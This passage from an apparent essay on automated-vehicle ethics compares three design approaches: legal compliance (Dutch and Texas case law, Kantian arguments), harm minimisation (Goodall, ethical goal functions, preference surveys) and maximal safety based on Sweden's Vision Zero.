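Prakken gives a different reason to trust the law as a guide: it rests on the same values as traffic ethics. When following a specific rule would lead to a bad result, a general exception usually applies. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, for example, forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and overrides specific rules when following them would be dangerous. Another Dutch principle excuses a driver who safely runs a red light when this is necessary to get a wounded person to hospital in time.

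Dutch liability law adds strong reasons to be careful. The owner of a motor vehicle must pay for injuries to a pedestrian or cyclist unless the crash was due to *force majeure*, meaning events outside the driver's control. Courts seldom accept this defence, because they do not consider it improbable that someone will cross suddenly or cycle without lights. If the victim is under 14, the owner is liable even if the child ran carelessly into the road. A driver who wants to avoid liability therefore has to expect other people's mistakes. Prakken concludes that developers should put less effort into "moral algorithms" for dilemmas and more into careful driving that prevents them.

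In the closest thing to a dilemma that Prakken reports from the Dutch courts, a driver swerved left at night to avoid a roe deer and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. Principle 0 is stricter, because it would forbid a planner to make that swerve if the other car was in view.

People with the same values can still reach different conclusions. Two people who care about safety and efficiency may disagree about whether to pass a row of parked cars at 20 or 40 km/h. Neither value determines how to divide risk fairly between the people in a vehicle and the people outside it.

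Prakken's support for Principle 2A is also doubtful. Prakken considers some breaches of the traffic code socially acceptable, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit in a line of cars that are all doing so. Automated driving should therefore be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one influence among several. The claim that law and ethics almost completely coincide is more plausible when people apply the law this flexibly than when a planner follows it to the letter.

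### When legal duties conflict

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a 2019 conference paper based on Kant's philosophy of law, supports legal compliance but denies that existing law settles every case. Kant distinguished duties of right, which the state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which depend on a person's motives and which nobody can enforce. The paper's thesis is that automated vehicles should follow only duties of right. These concern outward behaviour, so a machine can fulfil them without motives. A vehicle that acted on somebody's ethical opinions would impose those opinions on people who do not share them.

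For Kant, an action is right if it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under laws that apply to all. Such a system must not impose contradictory duties, because nobody could consent to being punished whatever they do. If two legal duties conflict, a public authority, such as a legislature or court, must therefore revise one of them. Suppose one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of a military base, and an agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Drivers who reach the sign will break one of the laws until someone moves it or amends a law.

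The paper applies the same reasoning to a fatal case. Five people are illegally crossing an interstate highway, and an automated car cannot brake in time. It can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Under strict liability, where the manufacturer pays regardless of fault, one death costs less than five, so the manufacturer will program the car to swerve. Under contributory negligence, where victims who were at fault cannot recover damages, it will program the car to continue straight. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* treats both outcomes as legitimate because a public authority has settled the matter in each place. Where no law applies, the paper concludes that one may resolve the conflict however one wishes, which gives developers little guidance.

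D'Amato and colleagues take a very different position, since their Principle 0 protects the motorcyclist everywhere. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a manufacturer would probably face significant liability for a vehicle designed to kill one person to save five. According to the Kantian paper, liability would encourage that design in some places. So people who agree that vehicles should obey the law can still disagree about who would die as a result.

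Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, also want public authorities to decide, but for another reason. For them, a moral question is about what I should do with regard to other people's interests, and a political question is about what we should do to achieve our shared ends with the means we have. A driver in an emergency faces a moral question, but an automated vehicle cannot ask itself anything. Its regulators face a political question, because they are designing a transport system for a society whose members disagree about morality. Citizens' moral views still matter to lawmakers, but as social facts to take into account. A survey such as the Moral Machine can show what most people think, but not that they are right.

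Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues use the necessity defence to answer an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. An automated vehicle stops suddenly for a small branch in its lane because a double yellow line forbids it to go round, and the stop might cause a crash. Lin argues that a human driver would sensibly cross the line. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that the law would allow this too, if the oncoming lane is clear and crossing prevents a collision from behind. But this reply only applies when another vehicle is close behind. On an empty road, stopping endangers nobody, so the automated vehicle has to wait unless the traffic code makes an exception for obstructions.

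The political argument is a good reason for manufacturers not to settle these matters privately, but it does not support any particular rule. A parliament that cared most about reducing deaths could require every vehicle to minimise expected harm, and complying with the law would then mean minimising harm.

### Where the law gives no clear instruction

All of these arguments depend on developers being able to find out what the law requires, but often they cannot do so precisely. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but a planner needs a number. Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. Prakken suggests that developers need only a policy that complies with such terms, not their full legal meaning, and that industry and government could agree on this policy.

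Driving too cautiously can be illegal. Prakken describes how Californian police stopped a Google car travelling at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. The police considered driving that slowly a breach of the rule against impeding traffic.

The meaning of a traffic law can stay uncertain for decades, as the Texas lane rule shows. The state enacted the rule in 1947, and its highest criminal court had still not interpreted it when *Leming* came up in 2016. The four judges in that case thought that leaving the lane without good reason was an offence even if it endangered nobody. In November 2022 the same court took the opposite view in *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin*, where the rear tyre of a rented truck had run along the lane marking for a few seconds. Six of the nine judges held that leaving the lane is an offence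 only if it is unsafe. They added that, without this safety condition, a duty to stay in lane "as nearly as practical" would be unconstitutionally vague, because drivers could not tell when they had broken it.

D'Amato and colleagues published their principles the same year, relying on *Leming*. Their main conclusion still holds, since a vehicle may move over for a branch when it is safe. But a planner that strictly followed *Leming* would have treated some harmless drifting as illegal.

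Rulings like these apply in only one state, and D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that few traffic violations reach an appeals court. Judges also vary in how literally they read the code. One Florida court accepted that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop. Another listed several exceptions to the usual presumption that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent.

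Rules conflict within a single code as well. The Dutch regulations address this by ranking their provisions. A police officer's signal takes priority over signs and rules, for example, so a driver may stop in a junction when an officer orders it. But the ranking did not cover a conflict between the general priority rules and a rule that drivers who are reversing, turning or changing lanes must give way to everyone. The Supreme Court settled that conflict in 2002. Human drivers can handle such gaps with common sense and hand gestures, and police officers can overlook the result, but developers have to specify what the vehicle will do.

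Finally, a vehicle can obey the law and still be dangerous. D'Amato and colleagues state that RSS, which aims to guarantee that no collision occurs, requires a considerably greater following distance than the legal duty of care does. They prefer the shorter distance because a planner that must stay far from everybody has fewer escape routes when something goes wrong and also holds up traffic. But the shorter distance protects people only while others behave reasonably.

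### Harm minimisation under another name

When following the traffic code would lead to a bad result, defenders of compliance can reply that the law includes more than the code. This reply handles the cases of the fallen branch and the pedestrian on the empty road, but it also makes legal compliance look more like harm minimisation. The sixth element of the necessity defence involves comparing the harm avoided with the harm caused. Under Principle 1, the vehicle predicts whether obeying a rule would do greater harm, and under Principle 2B it judges which risks are unreasonable. If the law always permitted whatever did the least harm, a law-abiding planner would be no different from a harm-minimising one.

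D'Amato and colleagues prevent this through Principle 0 and by measuring harm only by whether a collision occurs. When only one person is in danger, their planner will usually do what a harm-minimising planner does. The two planners differ when avoiding a collision would put a third person at risk.

It is less certain that the law itself contains these limits. Courts have been very reluctant to accept necessity as a justification for killing an innocent person. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a companion to eat. In *Re A* (2001), the English Court of Appeal did allow surgeons to separate conjoined twins although this would kill the weaker one, but both would otherwise have died within months. These cases support a ban on killing one person to save another, but they are much weaker support for a ban on causing a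 trivial injury to prevent a serious one.

In a variant of the earlier example of the pedestrian between the parked cars, swerving would only scrape a slow lorry in the next lane and almost certainly hurt nobody. Principle 0 forbids the scrape because the lorry driver had no part in the conflict, but a jury applying Florida's six elements might well excuse it.

D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but they expect the public to trust vehicles more if no engineer has calculated what one person is worth compared with another. In this example, that policy leaves the pedestrian worse off. A developer could add an exception for minor harms, but would then need a scale for comparing injuries, which the strict principle was meant to avoid. Even without the exception, a planner needs some measure of severity, such as impact speed, because the principles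 require the vehicle to use all its braking and steering to mitigate an unavoidable collision.

The philosopher Santoni de Sio hoped that the doctrine of necessity could lead people to agree about driverless cars even if they disagree about which moral principles justify harm. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his proposal does not achieve this. One obstacle appears in the lorry example, where a literal reading of the sixth element allows the vehicle to scrape the lorry, but reading it together with Principle 0 does not. The jury instructions do not specify which reading is right, so the choice between them is partly a moral one.

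## The case for harm minimisation

Traffic rules exist largely to prevent harm. Highway authorities paint double yellow lines where overtaking could cause a head-on crash, so a vehicle that hits a pedestrian rather than cross into an empty lane defeats the purpose of the rule it is following. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, conclude that a vehicle should break a rule whenever keeping it would cause more harm. Unlike D'Amato and colleagues, a strict harm minimiser applies this principle even when breaking the rule puts someone else at risk.

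### Rules as a means to safety

In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021), Reed, Leiman and colleagues apply this reasoning to the ban on driving on the pavement. British law makes an exception for drivers who need to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency, but there is very little case law on what the exception covers. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law, asked when an automated vehicle should be able to mount the kerb. Most respondents accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. About a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority opposed it in all circumstances, because people on the pavement might be unable to get out of the way.

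Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody could write all the exceptions in advance. Mounting the kerb may be safe at walking pace on an empty pavement and deadly outside a busy café, with countless situations in between. The vehicle therefore has to compare the risks of obeying and breaking the rule in each situation, a task they call "far from trivial".

A consequentialist can still want vehicles to follow most rules most of the time, because other road users rely on them to do so. Reed and colleagues cite the engineer Noah Goodall, who found in 2021 that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought the way they stopped at junctions probably contributed. A planner that minimises harm has to account for the risk of surprising the driver behind.

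### What people would choose in advance

A second argument for harm minimisation starts from self-interest. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made it in 2017, and Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct and then criticise it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. Like D'Amato and colleagues' social contract, it is contractarian, meaning it justifies a rule by showing that everyone has reason to agree to it.

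Suppose all owners could choose whether their cars minimise total harm or protect their own occupants above all else. The table gives invented figures for one owner's risk of death per million trips.

| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises harm | 2 | 4 |
| Owner's car protects its occupants | 1 | 3 |

Each owner is safer in a car that protects its occupants, whatever the other owners choose. Everyone therefore chooses such a car and faces a risk of 3, when the risk would have been 2 if everyone had chosen a harm-minimising car. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off. Some owners would accept a harm-minimising car, but only if others did too. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the same setting should be mandatory for everyone.

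Gogoll and Müller then ask which setting self-interested people would pick. They think each person should assume an equal chance of being in any position in a future crash, since nobody knows which one they will occupy. Suppose a car can save either its one passenger or four pedestrians. Someone equally likely to be any of the five has an 80% chance of dying if the car protects its passenger, but only 20% if it minimises harm.

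The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning about the distribution of resources. If a society has *N* positions, and position *i* brings a person utility (roughly, well-being) of *Uᵢ*, then someone with an equal chance of each position has an expected utility of:

Σ (1/*N*) × *Uᵢ* = (Σ *Uᵢ*) / *N*

The right-hand side is the average utility of the whole society. A self-interested person who does not know their position will therefore choose whatever maximises that average, as a utilitarian would. Harsanyi imposed this ignorance as a condition of fairness, but Hübner and White point out that Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about crashes.

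People probably have some idea whether they are more likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian in a crash. They do not know which crash they will be in, but they know whether they own a car and whether they walk to work. Someone who never travels by car will never be the passenger, and so has no selfish reason to give the passenger's position the same weight as the pedestrian's. Harsanyi's version of the argument works better, but it depends on a moral claim about fairness as well as on self-interest.

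Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would justify the "survival lottery", John Harris's 1975 thought experiment. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Fewer people die overall, so everyone's chances of survival improve, yet the scheme seems plainly wrong. A consequentialist can reply that the lottery would harm people by making them live in fear, but the killing would seem wrong even if nobody were afraid. Hübner and White would apply harm minimisation only to people already involved in a crash.

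### Goodall's early proposal

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, turned harm minimisation into a plan for engineers. The vehicle would compare possible trajectories by their expected harm. The hardest technical task is estimating outcomes and their probabilities, and the hardest moral one is placing death, injury and property damage on a single scale of severity.

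In Goodall's example, an automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle has three options:

- It can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving one vehicle.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving two vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past the bus. This avoids a crash if the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely, and otherwise causes a severe crash involving two vehicles.

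Suppose that the developers score these crashes at 8, 5 and 9, and that the bus has a 10% chance of swinging back. Squeezing past then has an expected severity of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the vehicle should hit the bus head-on, which scores 5. If the bus had more than about a 44% chance of swinging back, squeezing past would be better. The right choice therefore depends on predicting what the bus driver will do in the next second.

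Goodall proposed introducing a harm-minimising system in three phases. In the first, the vehicle would minimise overall damage under rules that most people accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users takes priority. Where those rules were not enough to decide, it would use a safety metric that ethicists had helped to design. If the rules conflicted or the right action was unclear, the vehicle would "brake and evade". In the second phase, a neural network would learn from people's ratings of real and simulated crashes, within the limits of the first-phase rules. In the third, the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

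The rule that vulnerable road users come first already departs from pure harm minimisation. Expected harm includes a pedestrian's greater risk of severe injury compared with a car occupant's, so giving the pedestrian any further priority means accepting more total expected harm.

### Ethical goal functions

Goodall wanted developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on the standards. Reed and colleagues would give the decision to legislators, who would enact an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what society wants vehicles to achieve. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester had developed the idea for AI systems in general. Its simplest form is a weighted sum, which Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, write as:

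*U*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *uᵢ*(*Aᵢ*(*x*))

Here *x* is a possible state of the world and *Aᵢ* is an attribute of it, such as the physical harm to a pedestrian. The function *uᵢ* converts the attribute into a score, and the weight *wᵢ* sets how much that score counts. The vehicle takes the action with the highest expected total.

The vehicle's choice of speed, for example, might depend on the risk of a collision, the road, the weather, the vehicle's condition and the behaviour of other road users. Reed and colleagues want safety to be the main aim, but the function can also include features of the action or of the people it affects. It therefore counts as harm minimisation only if harm has most of the weight. If legality had enough weight, the same function would produce a strictly law-abiding vehicle.

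Reed and colleagues suggest that an international body, such as the United Nations forum on road safety, should design the framework, and that each country should set its own values after public consultation. Officials could test a proposed function in simulation and revise it as they gained experience. A car crossing a border would switch to the local function. Manufacturers could make their cars feel sporty or comfortable within these limits, but owners could not alter the function. This rules out the "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let occupants choose whether the car protects them, protects others or treats everyone equally. Reed and colleagues object that a passenger who chose self-protection might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

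The proposal responds to an expert group's 2020 report for the European Commission. The group's fourth recommendation calls for careful thought about when automated vehicles may break traffic rules. Under a goal function, they may do so when breaking a rule scores better than obeying it. After a crash, the manufacturer could use the function to show why the vehicle acted as it did.

The group's first recommendation is that automated vehicles should cause less physical harm to their users and other road users than conventional driving does, or at least no more. A goal function helps less here, because a vehicle can pick the highest-scoring action every time and still crash more often than human drivers do if it misjudges what is in front of it. Only crash data can show whether the vehicles meet the recommendation.

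### What people want to count

Legislators writing such a function would need to know what the public thinks should go into it. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) made a first attempt to find out in *Self-driving but guided by people*. They analysed 1,502 responses to a UK online survey about a self-driving shuttle bus, with respondents recruited mostly through Facebook. On a scale from 0 to 10, agreement averaged 7.32 that the bus should break a rule to avoid a collision, for example by crossing double white lines to miss a pedestrian, and 7.68 that it should not break a rule merely to avoid holding up traffic. These answers fit the view that rules should yield to safety but not to convenience. However, the 15 people who attended two workshops in London strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road.

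Gros and colleagues tested a longer list of attributes on 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a university campus. In one scene, an empty vehicle with failed brakes approaches a crosswalk where a cashier and a lawyer are crossing. Participants rated how relevant each attribute was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), in critical scenes, where harm was likely, and in non-critical scenes, where it was unlikely. The table gives the average ratings.

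| Attribute | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Vulnerability of the person, such as a disability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Person's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Whether the person has had a full life | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing at random | 2.39 | 2.03 |
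| Damage to the vehicle | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Physical harm received the highest ratings in both kinds of scene, and legality mattered less when lives were at stake. But these ratings cannot serve as weights. Where several scenes tested the same attribute, the researchers reported its highest average, because they wanted to know whether it was ever relevant. The ratings also do not show how much of one attribute people would give up for another.

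*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) measured such trade-offs in a choice experiment with 89 people at a Dutch university, 78% of them students. Each participant made 24 choices between two vehicle actions and a third option of doing nothing. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, legality, the victim's responsibility and whether the victim had had a full life.

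The resulting goal function has two stages. If one action leads to no injury or a minor one, and the other to a serious injury or death, the vehicle takes the less harmful action. If both fall in the same group, it compares their weighted sums. The researchers estimated the weights with a logit model, which assumes that people are more likely to choose an action the further its sum exceeds the other's. Leaving aside the option of doing nothing, the probability of choosing action A over action B is:

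P(A) = *e*^U(A) / (*e*^U(A) + *e*^U(B))

In the life-threatening scenes, a death instead of a serious injury lowered an action's sum by about 1.15, and a severe legal violation by the vehicle lowered it by 1.87. A vehicle that followed these weights literally would let someone die rather than be seriously injured if this avoided a severe legal violation. Yet when asked directly, every participant said physical harm should always count, and only 13% said the same of legality. Individual weights are unreliable because many of the estimates were strongly correlated, and the researchers removed several before testing how well the model predicted choices.

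The researchers also assumed, based on a pilot study, that participants would avoid a serious injury whatever else was at stake. They therefore included no choice between a serious injury and a minor one in the main experiment.

The simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gros and colleagues present the model as a first step, and it shows that researchers can derive a goal function from people's choices. But a legislature that enacted this one would impose an average that many participants did not share. The sample was also unusual, since only 8% mainly travelled by car.

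### Predicting the outcome

Even if legislators chose the weights well, the vehicle would have to apply them to outcomes it could only predict. Gerdes's objection that nobody can do this calculation instantly is partly about computing time, but bad estimates are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of the pedestrian between parked cars, braking gave 0.05 expected deaths, and swerving was better only if the chance of a head-on crash was below 12.5%. If the planner estimates that chance at 2% when it is actually 15%, it swerves and raises the expected deaths from 0.05 to 0.06.

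Goodall's fallback of braking and evading is one reply, but it helps only if the vehicle detects its own uncertainty. A safety margin would help with small errors. If the planner swerves only when swerving is predicted to at least halve the harm, the limit on the chance of a head-on crash falls to 6.25%. The mistaken estimate of 2% is still below that limit, so the planner would still swerve.

Harm minimisers can also reply that every goal depends on prediction. D'Amato and colleagues' planner has to predict collisions too, although it needs fewer predictions because it does not compare one person's injuries with another's. Hübner and White add that fixed limits make a car's behaviour easier for other drivers to anticipate and easier to explain after a crash.

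### The helmeted motorcyclist

Harm minimisation can also cause problems when its predictions are accurate. Suppose a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists. One wears a helmet and would have a 10% chance of dying, and the other has no helmet and would have a 16% chance. A harm-minimising vehicle would hit the rider with the helmet. Goodall, who raised this problem in 2014, notes that by the same logic, a car would hit whichever of two vehicles had the better safety rating. Harm-minimising vehicles would therefore target people for having paid for safety.

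The same reasoning applies to personal characteristics. Goodall cites Leonard Evans's analysis of US crashes, in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same crash, and a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. If a vehicle could recognise faces, minimising harm would therefore be a reason to steer it towards young men.

A consequentialist may reply that targeting riders who wear helmets would discourage people from wearing them, and so cause more deaths in the long run. This reply is weak because a vehicle would very rarely have to choose between two motorcyclists, whereas a helmet protects its wearer in every crash, so a sensible rider would still wear one. Targeting these riders seems wrong because it is unfair to people who took care, and it would be unfair even if nobody changed their behaviour.

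Developers could instead leave helmets, safety ratings and personal characteristics out of the calculation. The vehicle in the example would then treat the two riders alike. If it chose between them at random, the average risk of death would be 13%, three percentage points higher than if it hit the helmeted rider. Most people would probably accept that increase for the sake of fairness, but they would then have to accept that minimising total harm is not always the right goal.

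### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Sometimes the action that causes the least total harm kills the vehicle's own passenger. Hübner and White report surveys published in 2016 by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Most respondents praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to reduce the number of deaths, but a majority would not buy one and objected to regulations requiring them.

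The first part of this result is the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller described and would solve by making harm minimisation mandatory. The objection to regulation is harder to answer, because people who refuse to use harm-minimising cars may keep driving themselves. Suppose that automated cars in general use would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and that sacrificing passengers when necessary would prevent another 50. If requiring such sacrifices delayed general use by one year, the delay would cause as many deaths as the requirement prevented in 200 years. Bonnefon and colleagues warn of this effect but do not give these figures. A consequentialist might therefore prefer to let manufacturers sell cars that do not sacrifice their passengers, even though those cars would sometimes cause more harm in a crash.

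The objection may be weaker for robotaxis and buses, because their passengers do not buy the vehicle. In the UK survey, Reed and colleagues found average agreement of 6.96 out of 10 that a bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if this risked injuring its passengers. Respondents were more divided about whether the bus should put its passengers first when a collision with another vehicle was unavoidable (an average of 5.23). In both cases, they rated what a bus should do, not whether they would board it.

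Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car. Goodall warned that they could hide such a bias in a neural network, where it would be detectable only from long-term crash trends.

### When the total falls but some groups are worse off

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen object to judging automated vehicles by total harm. They imagine one system that lowers total deaths but kills more emergency workers at the roadside, and another that halves total deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. If 40,000 people had been dying each year, 7,000 of them pedestrians, the second system would cut the total to 20,000 but raise pedestrian deaths to 14,000. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 33,000 to 6,000, partly at the pedestrians' expense.

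In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives a more extreme hypothetical example. Automated cars replace all human drivers in the US, and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the public to care far more about the 10,000 children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they would be right to.

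Koopman argues that giving extra weight to pedestrians or children does not solve the problem, because in any single weighted number, gains for one group can offset losses for another. He proposes that vehicles meet several separate requirements, including causing no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles and not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen find the second requirement in the European expert group's first recommendation, which they interpret as protecting each category of road user. On that reading, a goal function that only adds up harm does not satisfy the recommendation.

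A harm minimiser will want engineers to remove the extra danger to pedestrians if they can do so without endangering anyone else. The two sides disagree only when protecting one group would cause more deaths in another than it prevents. Koopman and Widen quote a 2021 example from Goodall, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. If no better design is available, refusing to allow the vehicle means that 900 more people die. Koopman's case rests partly on a prediction about public acceptance, which a consequentialist can include in the calculation, and partly on fairness. Pedestrians who gain nothing from the vehicles would bear a higher risk for the benefit of passengers. They also know in advance that they are pedestrians, so Gogoll and Müller's assumption that everyone has an equal chance of every position does not hold for them.

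Koopman and Widen raise a separate objection to vehicles that break the law as a matter of policy. Suppose a vehicle rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction clear, and a study finds that this improves net safety by reducing rear-end collisions. They think people would still regard the vehicle as unreasonably dangerous, because its maker had automated a violation of traffic law. If it hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the company could be liable for negligence. Tesla had to recall a driving system it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

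Koopman accepts that a vehicle may break a rule in unusual circumstances, as a reasonable human driver would, so the objection applies to a company that decides on its own authority to ignore a rule every day, not to a vehicle that crosses a line to avoid a pedestrian. Reed and colleagues' proposal partly avoids the objection, because elected legislators would set the goal function and could approve rolling stops openly if the evidence supported them. The legislators would still have to account for pedestrians the sensors miss, because a full stop gives the vehicle more time to detect them.

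## The case for maximal safety

Legal compliance and harm minimisation both treat some road deaths as acceptable, either because the driver took reasonable care or because every alternative would have done more harm. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a bill adopting Vision Zero, a road safety policy that rejects this view. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) state the policy's ethical basis in *Vision Zero*: "It can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" on the roads. The policy provides the strongest arguments for maximal safety.

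### Vision Zero

The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* compares roads with railways, shipping and aviation, where it "goes without saying" that nobody should die in an accident. Vision Zero applies the same standard to driving.

Vision Zero also changes who is responsible for safety. Tingvall and Haworth explain that existing road systems make road users almost entirely responsible. After a crash, at least one of them has by definition broken the general rule to avoid accidents, so the law can blame that person. Under Vision Zero, road users must still follow the rules, but the system's designers have the ultimate responsibility. If road users break the rules through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. They therefore have to plan for a pedestrian who steps out illegally between parked cars.

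The developer of an automated vehicle designs part of the road transport system and also does the driving. *Vision zero: How it all started* argues that a professional provider must not trade citizens' life and health for benefits to society. That principle applies more naturally to a robotaxi company than to a private motorist, because the company sells transport and sets the driving policy for a whole fleet.

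Vision Zero aims to prevent deaths and serious injuries, not every collision. Tingvall and Haworth assume that accidents will happen, and derive maximum speeds from the force a human body can withstand inside a well-designed car or when hit by one. They suggest 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians can meet, 50 km/h at junctions where cars can hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where cars can collide head-on. A junction with frequent minor crashes can be safer, in their sense, than one with fewer, more serious ones.

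Maximal safety as defined earlier is stricter than Vision Zero, because even a scrape in a car park counts as a collision. A more defensible version would adopt Vision Zero's priorities, making death and serious injury as unlikely as possible and only then reducing minor collisions. This still differs from harm minimisation, which could accept one death to prevent a large enough number of minor injuries.

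### How the vehicle would drive

A vehicle built for maximal safety would set its speed by how far it can see, slowing down where parked cars block its view. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic already requires drivers to be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction, but many do not drive this way at night or in fog.

A maximally safe vehicle would also leave wide gaps. At 100 km/h, a vehicle with a half-second reaction time needs a gap of about 14 m if the car in front brakes no harder than the vehicle can. But if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the vehicle needs its whole stopping distance of about 69 m. A lane of 5 m cars with 69 m gaps would carry about 1,350 cars an hour, compared with about 3,050 with one-second gaps.

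A vehicle designed for maximal safety would expect people to break rules, and would give up its right of way whenever another driver seemed unlikely to yield. Unlike a vehicle that follows RSS, it would slow down for a pedestrian waiting at a red light, in case the pedestrian stepped out. Suryana and colleagues describe a less demanding standard called "roadmanship", under which a vehicle drives safely, avoids creating hazards and responds well to hazards that others create.

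### Why a machine can be more careful than a person

Few people could keep dropping back every time another driver took the gap in front of them. They get tired, run late and resent the other drivers. Software has none of these problems, so it can restore the gap each time. At 100 km/h, dropping back behind one more car adds less than three seconds to the trip, so even 20 cut-ins would add less than a minute.

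A fleet also repeats the same decision many times. Suppose passing a row of parked cars at a certain speed carries a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting someone. An individual driver can reasonably ignore a risk that small. But a company whose vehicles pass ten million such rows a month should expect one collision a month, and it chose the speed in advance, with time to consider the consequences.

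An automated vehicle also has weaknesses that human drivers do not, and may fail to detect a person whom any driver would notice. This is a further reason for caution, since a slower vehicle has more time to correct its mistakes, but it also means that careful driving rules do not guarantee a safe vehicle. Hölzer notes that even advocates of Vision Zero are cautious about automation and think that a human driver with good safety technology could, under certain conditions, be at least as safe as a fully automated car.

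### How much risk to accept

Any usable version of maximal safety has to give mobility some weight, and it is hard to decide how much. Tingvall and Haworth accept that reducing mobility can always increase safety dramatically. They propose making mobility depend on safety, so that a society that wants higher speeds has to pay for safer roads and vehicles. For instance, a city that wants traffic to exceed 30 km/h must separate it from pedestrians.

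This still involves a judgement about acceptable risk, because the body's tolerance has no sharp threshold. In the meta-analysis of pedestrian deaths mentioned earlier, the risk of death is about 5% for an impact at 30 km/h, so a lower speed limit would save more lives.

An example with invented collision rates shows the choice. A vehicle passes a 100 m row of parked cars at one of three speeds.

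| Speed | Time to pass | Collisions per million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7.2 seconds | 5 |
| 30 km/h | 12 seconds | 1 |
| 10 km/h | 36 seconds | 0.2 |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds about 1,330 hours of travel per million passes and prevents four collisions, or about 330 hours per collision prevented. Slowing further to 10 km/h adds about another 6,670 hours and prevents only 0.8 more collisions, or about 8,300 hours per collision prevented.

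A developer could assign a value to time and have the car stop slowing down when preventing another collision would add too many hours of travel. Alternatively, the developer could set a maximum risk, such as one collision per million passes, and have the car drive as fast as that allows, which here is 30 km/h. Setting a maximum is closer to Vision Zero, because no saving of time can justify exceeding it. But whoever sets it still has to consider how slow a trip people will tolerate.

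A defender of maximal safety could instead limit the delay, so that the vehicle drives as safely as possible without making the trip take more than, say, 25% longer. It would slow down where that prevents the most harm, perhaps outside a school, and drive normally where slowing down would achieve little.

Industry standards set a maximum acceptable risk, but in words rather than numbers. According to Koopman and Widen, the international standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves open whose concepts are valid. UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, requires an acceptable level of risk as defined in the safety case, which is the developer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The developer therefore has considerable freedom to decide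 what "safe" means.

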